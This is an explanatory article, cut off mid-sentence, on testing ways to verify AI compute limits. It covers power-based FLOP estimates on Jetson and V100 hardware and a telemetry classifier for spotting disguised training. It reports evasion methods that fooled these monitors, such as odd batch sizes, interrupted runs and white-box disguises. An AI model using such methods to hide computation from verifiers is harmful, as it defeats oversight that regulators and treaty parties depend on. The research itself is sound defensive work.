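# Small-scale testbeds for AI verification mechanisms, and what their findings can show

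## What is a small verification testbed, and what can it be asked to show?

A verification testbed is a controlled set-up, physical or simulated, in which researchers try out a way of checking what AI chips are doing. These chips are specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies use by the thousand to build and run large AI models. A testbed is usually far smaller. It might be a hobbyist's board, a workstation with two old server cards, one modern data-centre chip, or a computer model of a whole facility. Researchers build testbeds to learn about a situation that does not exist yet, in which a regulator or a rival government has to check whether someone is following a rule about AI.

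Suppose a treaty between the United States and China caps the amount of computation either side may use to train any one model. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* works through a milder version, in which each state must declare runs above that limit in advance and let the other monitor them. Inspectors from one country arrive at a data centre in the other. They may not read the developer's code or copy its model, since these are commercial and perhaps military secrets. They have the operator's declaration of what the chips did last month, and they may have a power meter on the supply line. Could readings from that meter expose a false declaration?

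Verification means giving one party justified confidence that another is keeping to an agreed rule. The prover runs the chips and claims to comply, and the verifier checks the claim. An evader is a prover that breaks the rule and tries to hide it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calls such a prover a "covert adversary", one that may gain from a violation but will commit it only if it can still appear compliant.

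Training is the computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs. Both happen on the same chips, but some treaty proposals would restrict training above a certain size and leave inference unrestricted. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that such an agreement requires a verifier who can tell the two apart. Telemetry here means readings taken from a chip or its surroundings while it works, such as power, temperature and memory use.

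The size of a run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs, each a single calculation such as a multiplication or addition. A chip that performed 10¹⁵ FLOP every second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶, the figure that three American states have written into law. Ten thousand such chips would need about four months.

### Why states would want a check

Two rival powers may both prefer a limit on AI development to an open race, yet each may refuse to hold back first. This problem is central to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. The paper argues that a side that holds back alone could be left at a strategic disadvantage, so an agreement may never come about unless each side can check on the other.

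Shavit focuses on chips because the largest training runs need hundreds or thousands of specialised processors working together for weeks or months, which leaves a large physical footprint. But a data centre that trains a permitted model looks much like one that trains a forbidden model, since the hardware is the same and only the code and data differ. He compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same type of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how long it runs and in what configuration. Inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have worked with that ambiguity since 1970.

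Shavit's scheme has three parts. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, and inspectors confirm, by a procedure that can include retraining, that the snapshot came from the run the developer declared. Governments also track chips through the supply chain to stop anyone building up a secret stock. Shavit acknowledges that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and that these chips, together with consumer hardware, limit how small a run the scheme could detect. He also acknowledges that the owner of a forbidden model can copy it without leaving a trace.

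According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier has to confirm that the prover's declared uses of chips are accurate and rule out undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features built into chips, taps on the network between chips, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Small testbeds are mainly relevant to the technical layers and to chips whose location the verifier already knows, and they can do little to help detect hidden data centres.

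For known chips, the central idea is compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets it out step by step. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did. The verifier checks the entries, perhaps by re-running a sample of them in a facility that both sides trust, or by classifying the work from external measurements. If the register passes these checks, the verifier can subtract the chip-hours it accounts for from the total and argue that too few remain for a forbidden run.

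Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the approaches they review are years of research away from use. They also think it will probably be difficult to classify chip activity from power readings when the evader is a well-resourced state, though temporary access to the code could help. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but they expect evaders to get round the technical layers until research has advanced a good deal. They suggest advancing it through pilot programmes and red teaming (having someone attack a system to find its faults), among other ways, and this work can start on testbeds. Testbed results will not settle whether a compute cap is a good rule, because a state could comply with one perfectly and still build something dangerous. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it to separate work.

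### The thresholds in law today

The compute thresholds now in law determine which developers owe which duties, and none of them forbids a large training run. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), developers of such models must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

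New York and Illinois both set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP. New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as WXXI News reported in October 2026. The Illinois act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also requires yearly audits by independent third parties. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP so far, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for the largest general-purpose models ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP.

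The United States has no federal equivalent. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the 10²⁶ figure for some obligations, but President Trump revoked the order. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026. A December 2025 presidential order proposes to override state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, but Mondaq's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update* advises companies that those laws remain enforceable unless courts rule otherwise.

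*flop around and find out llm training workload size*, an experiment on two older Nvidia chips, notes that these thresholds rest on what developers report about their own training runs. A state government may be able to accept this because it can fine a company that lies, but a rival power has no comparable way to punish the other side.

Verifying compliance with newer proposals would take more than counting operations. On 18 November 2026, a panel convened by California's governor recommended that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, and that the state have the power to limit the use of AI to design AI, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a related idea, a cap on the percentage of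 a company's computing that goes to research and development. These are recommendations, not law. To verify such a cap, an inspector would need to know how hard a chip worked and also what it was working on, which is much harder to infer from a power meter.

### Why researchers work small

Outsiders can rarely experiment on the clusters that train the most advanced models, because the owners need them for paying work and guard what runs on them. Researchers also can't study an AI verification treaty in operation, because none exists. They can still build a small version of the problem and see what fails.

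Small testbeds can also reveal failures early and at little expense. The two-chip experiment used Nvidia V100s, a model several generations old, because they allowed physical access to the hardware. On that workstation, adding readings of memory activity and of traffic over the interconnect (the links between chips) did not improve a simple estimate of training FLOP that already used power. The finding may not carry over to a large cluster, but it took one person only some weeks or months of work. A regulator who learned the same thing after fitting taps to ten thousand chips would have spent more time and money. There is also some demand for such findings. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, lists verification technology among seven areas in which it recommends that the United States prepare now, so that parties who distrust each other could later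 strike an agreement.

### Four kinds of testbed

**A single board or workstation** requires one purchase and the experimenter's time. Its owner can attach any sensor and repeat a run as often as needed. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano*, the predecessor of the V100 experiment, used a single-board computer that draws at most 25 watts. This computer cannot train a large language model, so the experiment used a surrogate, which is a harmless or cheaper stand-in for the real thing. The surrogate was a script that performs the steps of training on random text tokens. A set-up like this leaves out current data-centre chips and everything that happens when thousands of them work together. The sensor in this experiment also gave only one combined reading for the GPU and CPU.

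**Rented or borrowed data-centre chips** are the kind of hardware that verification would target. Costs rise with each chip and each hour, so tests use few chips. Ordinary cloud customers cannot attach a probe to a supply cable, so researchers rely on the chip's own counters or find a supplier with sensors already in place. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Amodo Design provided both an Nvidia H200 and the hardware to sense its current. Such tests omit the facility around the chip, including its cooling, its other tenants and the variation between chips.

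**Simulation** lets researchers study a whole data centre and run thousands of trials. Computer time costs little, and the main expense is the labour of building a believable model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a detector on simulated facility power against eight ways an operator might hide training. No outsider could run those tests in a working data centre. But a simulation contains only what its builders thought to include. If real power supplies smooth or distort the signal in a way the model omits, the detector has not been tested under those conditions.

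In a **staged exercise with people**, one team runs the machines and may cheat, another team inspects, and a referee knows what the first team actually did. Each trial takes more staff time and more of the site owner's goodwill than in any other kind of testbed, so an exercise yields few trials. The players also lack a state's years of preparation, and they don't risk prison or defeat in a war if the inspectors win. Exercises are still useful because three of the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe depend on personnel, and no bench experiment can show how an engineer behaves in an interview. The V100 experimenter wanted separate attacking and defending teams, as in the capture-the-flag contests that security specialists hold, but ran short of time and played both sides. A toy adversary is an experimenter in that position, with little time, money, skill or access compared with a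 real evader.

### Four claims of rising strength

A sentence such as "power monitoring detects AI training" can mean any of four things, and evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one.

The weakest claim a testbed can support is that the signal is measurable, meaning that a sensor reading changes with the activity of interest. To show this, an experimenter needs a trustworthy record of what the chip did and enough repeated runs to separate the effect from noise. In the FLOP experiments, software produces this record by calculating the number of operations from the shapes of the matrices. Multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix takes about 2*mkn* operations, regardless of how the hardware carries them out. For this kind of work, the board itself can be cheap.

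The next claim is that the signal can tell honest workloads apart, meaning those whose operators are not trying to hide anything. Testing this requires a wide range of permitted activity and held-out workloads, chips or models that were not used to build the detector. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports 97% accuracy in distinguishing training from inference and from non-AI computing on a single H200, using models the classifier had not seen. A verifier would want two separate figures: the detection rate, which is the share of violations flagged, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of permitted activity wrongly flagged. The choice of honest workloads also matters. Both FLOP experiments kept only runs in which the GPUs were busy at least 80% of the time, which is reasonable for a developer who wants value for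 money, but an evader may be willing to leave GPUs idle more often.

The claim that a method survives an evader therefore needs different evidence. The experimenters have to state a threat model, which sets out what they assume the evader knows, controls and can spend. The most demanding tests use a white-box evader, who knows exactly how the detector works. The experimenters should report how often each type of evasion succeeded at a fixed false-positive rate and what it cost, because an evasion that doubles the evader's computing bill is a partial success for the verifier. One successful evasion refutes a claim of robustness under those conditions, while a failed attempt shows only that this person did not find a way to evade the detector in the time available.

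A signal can pass the weaker tests and fail this one. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) estimates β, the largest amount of hidden computation that a power trace cannot exclude, as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity. On Nvidia A100 chips, the estimate was 1.16 in the worst case, so the power readings could not rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's entire declared capacity. When the verifier had further powers, including the right to re-run the declared work, the estimate fell as low as 0.059. A claim of robustness must therefore come with a list of the powers the verifier is assumed to have.

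The strongest claim is that a method works in a deployed regime. This claim requires external validity, meaning that a result holds outside the conditions that produced it. The evidence would have to come from working data centres over months, with sensors that the prover cannot tamper with and an agreed procedure for disputed alarms. Shavit's requirements include resisting government hacking groups that may attack the supply chain, keeping costs tolerable and protecting the prover's secrets. Error rates that look small on a bench can also produce many false alarms in deployment. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a verifier who makes 10,000 checks a day on innocent activity raises about 100 false alarms daily.

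How many false alarms or missed violations a government will tolerate is a political decision. War on the Rocks recounts an example from the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides bargained over on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven, but neither figure was derived from seismic data. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

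## Can the size of a training run be estimated from power use on cheap hardware?

A research fellow at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory tried to estimate the size of training runs from power use twice in 2026, first on a Jetson Orin Nano board and then on a workstation with two V100 chips. The resources were modest. NVIDIA prices the Super version of the board's developer kit at $249, and *Summer AI safety opportunities at UChicago XLab* says the laboratory's summer fellowship lasts ten weeks. The estimates were usually within 10 or 15% of the true count on honest workloads, but they were much less accurate under deliberate evasion.

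There are two usual ways to estimate the size of a training run. Someone who knows the model can count the floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, gives the rule of thumb 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data, where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains once on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who knows only the hardware can multiply the number of chips by the top speed of each chip, the length of the run and a guess at what fraction of that speed the developer achieved.

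A treaty inspector would probably not learn the model's parameter count, so the project built on the hardware method and replaced the guess with measurements. It was still an open question how well a chip's real rate of work can be estimated from its power use. *Mauricio Baker*, a page of project ideas from MATS, a research training programme, suggests modelling that relation in detail.

### From energy to operations

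Every operation switches transistors, and switching them takes energy. If each operation cost the same, an inspector could divide the energy a chip used by the cost of one operation and obtain the count. But a chip also draws power while idle, and it spends energy moving data. The estimator subtracts these costs first:

*C* = (*E* − *aD* − *bN* − *wt*) / *e*

- *C* is the estimated number of operations, in units of 10¹² FLOP (one TFLOP).
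- *E* is the net energy in joules: the power reading added up over the run, less what the chips would have drawn while idle.
- *D* is the data moved between the chips and their memory, in terabytes, and *a* is the energy cost per terabyte.
- *N* is the data that the two chips exchanged over their interconnect, and *b* is its cost per terabyte. The Jetson has one GPU, so its version of the formula has no such term.
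- *w* is a fixed overhead in watts for having any job running at all, and *t* is the length of the run in seconds.
- *e* is the energy cost of one TFLOP of computation.

The following numbers are illustrative, not taken from the experiments. Suppose two chips together draw 500 watts for 600 seconds, and would have drawn 80 watts while idle. Total energy is 300,000 joules and the idle share is 48,000, so *E*, the energy above idle, is 252,000 joules. Moving 200 terabytes to and from memory at 60 joules per terabyte uses 12,000 joules. Sending 20 terabytes over the interconnect at 100 joules per terabyte uses 2,000, and an overhead of 30 watts for 600 seconds uses 18,000. That leaves 220,000 joules for computation. At 4 joules per TFLOP, the estimate is 55,000 TFLOP, or 5.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

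The result depends heavily on *e*. If this job actually used 3.2 joules per TFLOP, the chips performed 68,750 TFLOP and the estimate is 20% too low. The inspector would see nothing wrong, because the power readings are accurate and the arithmetic is correct.

Kimpson and colleagues measured *e* on an Nvidia A100 by running matrix multiplications of known size. It ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 joules per TFLOP, about 25-fold. Most of the spread came from the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number and how it arranges them. Changing the format alone changed *e* by a factor of 13.5, while changing the values of the numbers changed it by a factor of 1.88. Within a single 16-bit format, *e* still ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 joules per TFLOP. A fixed *e* is therefore a reasonable approximation only for a narrow family of workloads.

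Within such a family, the approximation can be very good. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, ran almost 3,000 single-chip training runs on six models of GPU and compared power with the share of a chip's top speed that went into useful training operations. One straight line per chip predicted power with an error of around 10%. When they fitted a separate line for each combination of number format and batch size (the number of text sequences a chip processes in one step), the error fell to about 1%. They measured that 1% on the same runs they used to fit the lines, not on held-out runs.

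Their lines predict power from operations, but an inspector needs to estimate operations from power. Errors grow when the calculation is reversed. If half of a chip's power is a fixed draw unrelated to computation, a 10% error in total power becomes a 20% error in the estimated operations.

### Calibration and the reference count

The experimenter had to find the constants in the formula before using it. On the Jetson, a script only read the power sensor for 90 seconds, and the median reading, 0.642 watts, became the idle baseline. The experimenter then loaded a known number of bytes and watched the sensor to learn how memory activity relates to data moved. The remaining constants came from fitting the formula to training runs whose operation counts were already known. Overhead was the least certain of these, because no one can run a GPU job that is active but computes nothing.

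Each chip model needs its own calibration. Enskat and Wiesner found that power rose by 1.21 watts for each percentage point of top speed on one chip and by 4.49 watts on another. To calibrate, a treaty inspector would need either a trusted sample of every chip model on site or the prover's cooperation in running known jobs.

Calibration on both machines used versions of the surrogate script, which trained a transformer, the standard design for language models. The experimenter varied the model's width and depth, the sequence length, the batch size and several other settings. These runs used random tokens instead of real text, which does not change the number of operations but may change the energy used, since the energy of each operation depends on the values the chip multiplies. Neither experiment compared random text with real text.

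The requirement that GPUs be busy at least 80% of the time filters out idle chips but not inefficient ones. Enskat and Wiesner explain that the standard utilisation reading gives the share of time the chip is running anything at all. On one AMD chip they tested, this reading stayed at 100% throughout training, even when the chip was achieving about 1% of its top speed.

For ground truth, the experimenter used a counter in PyTorch, a common software library for building AI models, to calculate the number of operations from the matrix shapes. Both chips in the workstation processed matrices of the same shapes, so the total was twice one chip's count per step, multiplied by the number of steps.

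Even this count depends on a convention. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP, but notes that some profiling tools count the pair as one. Two parties using different conventions would get FLOP counts for the same run that differ by a factor of two.

Chips also perform more operations than the mathematics requires, because they multiply matrices in tiles of fixed size and fill the leftover space with zeros. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, measured the excess on two recent Nvidia chips. It averaged 2 to 3% for large matrices whose sides fit the tiles well, but could exceed 50% for matrices with sides under 512. Power readings include the energy used for this padding, but the PyTorch counter does not count the extra operations. The models on the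 workstation were only 512 to 2,048 numbers wide, so padding may account for part of the error there.

Software counts can also be badly wrong. Pedersen and colleagues at Nvidia describe a training job on 288 GPUs that reported using 54.27% of the chips' top speed, while counters on the chips showed 25.58%. The training software had used a formula that did not fit the model's newer design. Such an error is less likely in the two FLOP experiments because their surrogate models were conventional, but a verifier checking a developer's declaration could easily encounter one.

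### Results on honest workloads

On the Jetson, 21 of 26 configurations passed the 80% filter. The experimenter split these at random 200 times, each time calibrating the estimator on 14 and testing it on the other seven. The mean absolute error was 4.5%. Overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, leaving an average bias of −0.4%.

In 59% of the splits, however, the estimate for at least one of the seven test workloads was off by more than 10%, the experimenter's target limit. A few difficult workloads could account for this. If the estimates for just two of the 21 workloads were always off by more than 10%, at least one of those two would land in the test set in about 57% of splits. An estimator with an average error of 4.5% could therefore still fail consistently on certain kinds of model, and someone trying to evade verification would need only one such kind.

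The workstation experiment was larger. Of 91 configurations, 88 passed the filter, and the experimenter recorded ten runs of each. The experimenter again split the workloads at random 200 times, using two-thirds for calibration and one-third for testing. With all three inputs (power, memory activity and interconnect traffic), the median error was 15.1%. Leaving out interconnect traffic did not change the error. With power alone, it fell to 12.9%.

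Using fewer inputs gave a better estimate, probably in part because the power reading already includes the energy spent on moving data. The memory sensor added little because it measures how often the memory interface is active, not how many bytes cross it. Each additional input also adds a constant to fit, and a constant that fits the calibration runs can be wrong for the test runs.

The experimenter then tried a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. It used the same three signals, along with the length of the run and some ratios between them. One version estimated the operations directly and another corrected the power-only formula. Both reached a median error of 10.4%, narrowly missing the 10% target. This was the best result among five estimators compared on the same 88 workloads, so it probably understates the error slightly. Testing the chosen estimator on workloads that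 played no part in the choice would have given a fairer figure.

| | Jetson board | V100 workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | One small GPU | Two older data-centre GPUs |
| Power reading | GPU combined with other processors | Each GPU card separately |
| Number format | 32-bit | 16-bit |
| Workloads kept | 21 of 26 | 88 of 91 |
| Error on held-out workloads | 4.5% (mean) | 15.1%, 12.9% or 10.4% (median), depending on the estimator |

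The table can't show how much accuracy falls when a second chip is added, because the type of chip, the number format, the sensor and the range of models also changed. The error statistics differ too, since the Jetson's 4.5% is a mean and the two-chip figure is a median. A few large errors raise a mean but barely move a median, so the Jetson's median error was probably below 4.5% and the real gap between the two sets of results wider than it looks. Isolating the effect of the second chip would require running the same workloads on one V100 and then on two, and reporting the same statistic for both.

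Each experiment also used only one number format, although format was the largest source of variation in the A100 measurements. On the V100s, the experimenter chose 16-bit numbers, the lowest precision available on that hardware, and argued that an evader would gain nothing by moving to 32-bit. This is correct, since 32-bit operations use more energy and would make a run look larger. But newer chips support 8-bit and even 4-bit formats, and experiments on V100s can't show how the estimator would handle them.

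Both experiments used software on the machine to read power sensors built into the hardware. A real verifier would want a separate meter that the prover cannot alter. Enskat and Wiesner compared built-in readings with external measurements for two GPUs and found that the two rose and fell together almost perfectly, with a constant difference due to the rest of the computer. Their result suggests that an external meter could replace the built-in sensor on a single machine when nobody is interfering.

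Instead of measuring power, a verifier could read on-chip counters that record how busy the arithmetic units are. Pedersen and colleagues compared these readings with the utilisation that the software reported across 608 production training jobs and found a correlation of 0.78. Some of the disagreement came from errors in the software, as in the 288-GPU job. The prover controls the chips that hold the counters, so a verifier would have to trust the readings. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes purpose-built secure processors that would count operations directly and attach a verifiable receipt to each intermediate result.

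### Results against an evader

On the workstation, the experimenter also played a developer trying to make a run look smaller. Under the rules, the developer had full control of the machine and knew in general how the estimator worked, but did not know its exact code. The developer could not tamper with the sensors or use any method that more than doubled the GPU-hours needed for the same number of operations. The experimenter had also built the estimator, so in practice the developer knew more than the rules allowed. The experimenter calibrated three versions of the estimator on honest runs, froze them, and then tried five kinds of evasion.

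Two of these targeted the workload monitor, a program that decides when one job ends and the next begins. Interrupting a run caused the monitor to record it as four jobs, but a run that was slowed down was still recorded as one. The interrupted run used as much energy as before, so the error was in how the work was divided into jobs, not in how it was measured. This error would still matter under a limit on the size of any one run, because four small runs may each be legal where one large run is not. A verifier could avoid it by adding up all the work on a set of chips over a month, but would then need another way to tell one large project from several small ones.

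The other three kinds of evasion aimed to make the estimate itself too low. Limiting the chips' power had no effect beyond the normal range of error. Unusual model shapes and batch sizes pushed the error outside that range at the extremes tested, and batch size had the largest effect. Under the strongest strategy, the median error rose to about 25%. In the worst configuration, the estimate was 41% too low.

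Enskat and Wiesner's measurements help explain why batch size matters. Between their smallest and largest batches, the rate of useful operations grew by a factor of 36 to 72, depending on the chip, while power at most doubled. Energy per operation therefore varies greatly with batch size. Enskat and Wiesner could correct for this because they knew the batch size of every run. A verifier who is not allowed to see the developer's code would have to rely on the batch size the developer declares, even though the developer's declaration is what the verifier is trying to check.

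Of the three estimators, the neural network was the most accurate on honest runs but the easiest to fool, so a regulator who chose by accuracy on honest runs would have picked the worst one for catching a cheat. The experimenter reports that its error rose by 36%, apparently meaning percentage points. A network can closely fit the patterns in its calibration data, but nothing constrains it to give sensible estimates for workloads unlike any in that data. The simple formula is less accurate on familiar workloads, but its form leaves less room for large errors on unfamiliar ones.

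The altered runs appear to have been about as efficient as honest ones, but the effect of the evasions on the model's quality is unknown. The experiment used random tokens, which contain nothing to learn, so it could not show whether a developer using these settings would get a good model in a reasonable time. If the settings spoiled the training, an evader would have little reason to use them.

The weakness also appears on a newer chip, the A100. Kimpson and colleagues constructed pairs of A100 runs that used the same total energy. One run in each pair did only its declared work, and the other did the same declared work plus hidden work equal to 19% to 41% of the machine's declared capacity. An estimator that uses only total energy could not tell the two runs apart.

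### A 41% error at the legal threshold

An estimator that under-reports by 41% shows 59% of the true figure. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could therefore use about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost 70% over the limit, before the estimate reached the threshold. If the estimator under-reported by 25%, the developer could use about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The verifier could set the alarm below the limit. If 41% really were the worst case, an alarm at 0.59 × 10²⁶ would catch every run above the limit. It would also flag an honest developer whose run was accurately estimated at 0.7 × 10²⁶. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many honest runs fall in that range and how intrusive the follow-up inspection would be. After the Jetson experiment, the experimenter proposed that future results give the rates of false alarms and missed violations at a given threshold instead of an average error. Neither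 experiment's results have been reported this way yet.

The 1.7 figure illustrates what an error of this size would mean, but the experiments give no evidence that the same error would occur at 10²⁶ FLOP. Two V100s running at their full rated speed would need more than 12,000 years to perform that many operations, and the 41% comes from a few settings that one student tried on short surrogate runs over a summer. On a large modern cluster, the worst-case error could be smaller, because a developer has less freedom to choose unusual settings when the model has to work. It could also be much larger, because newer chips offer more number formats and a state would search for weaknesses for far longer.

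## Can chip telemetry reveal disguised training?

A company can use as many FLOP and as much energy serving a finished model for a month as it would training for a month, so a count of operations does not show what they were for. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* tests whether a chip's ordinary readings are enough to tell the two apart when the operator tries to disguise training as something else.

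Rahman and Tajdari considered two kinds of evader. The first is a customer who rents chips from a cloud company and controls only the software that runs on them. This customer might split a large training run among several providers to keep each part below a reporting threshold, and the providers can detect this only if each can recognise training on its own machines. The second owns the data centre and controls all of its software. The method works against an owner only if special hardware prevents forged readings, and current chips lack that protection.

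### Nine readings and 1,404 runs

Nvidia's management library, NVML, lets any operator read a chip's condition. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of its readings once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and received from the host computer. Taking these readings did not measurably slow the chip, and none of them contains model weights, training data or code.

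The dataset contains 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Training accounted for 867 of the runs, and 421 of these used some form of disguise. Inference accounted for 352, and the remaining 185 covered idle chips or other computing, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The largest models trained had 70 billion parameters, and the largest machines had eight chips.

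The whole collection took about 65 hours of clock time, or less than three minutes per run. The data therefore show how many runs begin, but include very little of the long, steady middle of a training run that lasts for weeks. This could matter because some of the classifier's measurements describe how memory fills up in the first 30 seconds, and a verifier who starts reading halfway through a run would not have them.

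To build the classifier, Rahman and Tajdari cut the readings into windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculated 166 features for each, such as the average power, how much it fluctuated, and whether it did so at regular intervals. A random forest then labels each window as training or not by combining the results of 400 decision trees, each of which is a sequence of yes-or-no tests on the features. The forest was right 98.2% of the time, compared with 89.8% for a much simpler method that only adds up weighted features.

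Features that describe change over time are necessary because honest inference can look like training in a single snapshot. One snapshot measure is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves. Rahman and Tajdari measured it for 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 101 of them (35%) fell within the range typical of training.

### Why whole families of evasion have to be held out

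The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of windows from 1,396 of the 1,404 runs. It flagged 98.9% of the windows that contained training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of those that did not. The paper presents the 98.2% as the result without an adversary, but those 1,396 runs must include at least 413 of the 421 disguised ones.

For this figure, Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on runs they had not used to build it. But they had recorded about nine runs of each workload, so the runs used to build the classifier usually included others of the same workload, with the same disguise. A high score under those conditions shows that the classifier can recognise an evasion method that was in the data used to build it, but a real evader would look for a new one.

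Rahman and Tajdari therefore grouped the evasion methods into 20 families and ran a stricter test. They built the classifier on honest workloads and other families, then tested it on a family they had left out completely. In each of five rounds, they first played the evader and designed new families to exploit the current classifier's weaknesses, then played the verifier and rebuilt the classifier with the new examples.

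| Round | Kind of evasion | Caught by the classifier from before the round | Caught once the classifier had seen the family | Caught when the family was held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Nearly all runs, honest and disguised | – | 98.2% (accuracy) | – |
| None | Honest workloads only | – | 100% (accuracy) | 97.6% (accuracy) |
| 1 | Changing how heavily the chip works | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
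| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating other computing | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined methods on one chip | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Methods that use several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | White-box evasion | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

The 100% scores are weak evidence that the classifier would catch a new disguise. In the first round, it caught every disguise it had seen, but only 59% of the training in one family when that family was held out. Accuracy on honest workloads also fell, from 100% to 97.6%, when Rahman and Tajdari held out a whole workload instead of just a run.

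The held-out scores are probably still somewhat too high. Rahman and Tajdari added features after the third and fifth rounds in response to the evasions they had just tried, so a "held-out" family had sometimes already influenced the design of the classifier tested on it. Scores from the classifier as it stood before each round avoid this problem, because none of its features had been added in response to that round's new evasions. These scores are much lower, with the classifier catching about half of the disguised training in the third round and as little as 6% in the fifth.

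In the fifth round, the evader could examine the classifier from round four. Rahman and Tajdari describe this as a disaster scenario, but *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, a forum reply to their work, treats it as the normal case between states. The 43–87% in the table comes from a rebuilt classifier that the evader had not examined. Nobody has yet tested the final classifier against an evader who has examined it, and Rahman and Tajdari leave further white-box rounds to future work.

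They also report an average. Over the 18 families that did not use white-box access, the classifier caught 95.2% of held-out evasion, and over all 20 it caught 92.2%. These averages give each family equal weight, but an evader would choose the family that works best. The score fell below 90% in five of them:

- two that change how heavily the chip works (59% and 80%)
- one that mixes training with inference (87%)
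- two white-box families (87% and 43%).

The 43% comes from only three variants of light fine-tuning, which adjusts a small number of weights in an existing model. That weakness might be tolerable under a treaty that caps very large training runs, but it would be more serious under a rule against modifying a model after inspectors had approved it.

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have a structural advantage. The lowest held-out score on single-chip evasion supports this, rising from 59% in round one to 98% in round four. But several of the fourth-round evasion families combined methods from earlier rounds, so they were less new to the classifier than "held-out" suggests. The lowest score then fell to 43% when the evader gained white-box access. Rahman and Tajdari also designed both sides, and they wrote all their evasions in PyTorch, without the custom low-level code that a skilled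 team could write.

A low detection rate per window may matter less over a long run. An hour contains 120 windows of 30 seconds. If the classifier flags 43% of them at random, a disguised run sets off about 50 alarms an hour, while honest work sets off about four at the 3.06% false-alarm rate, a difference a verifier could easily detect. But the 43% could also mean that some variants set off the alarm nearly every time and others almost never do, in which case watching for longer would not help catch the second group. The family averages do not show which explanation is closer to the truth, but the share of windows flagged in each run would.

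The results on machines with several chips are the most encouraging for a treaty on large runs. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of the held-out evasion, and even the version trained without any evasion caught at least 72%. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the distinctive traffic between chips during training. But none of their nine readings measures the direct links between chips, so the classifier could have detected this traffic only through its effects on readings such as power. They also tested only one machine at a time, and links between machines work differently.

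Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that the tests behind the 3.06% false-positive rate did not include large data-processing jobs or inference that serves many users at once. AI companies' chips run that kind of inference whenever they answer the public, so the false-positive rate on the most important kind of permitted work is still unknown.

### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari give a physical reason why training should be hard to hide. During training, a model first processes a token and then works backwards through its layers to calculate how each weight should change. The forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token and the backward pass about 4, which gives the usual estimate of 6 for training. Inference needs only the forward pass, so training the same model on the same tokens takes about three times as many operations and, they argue, three times the energy. An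 evader can shift this energy use around or train less, but cannot remove the difference and still update the weights.

The argument holds only if the number of tokens is the same. For a model with *P* parameters:

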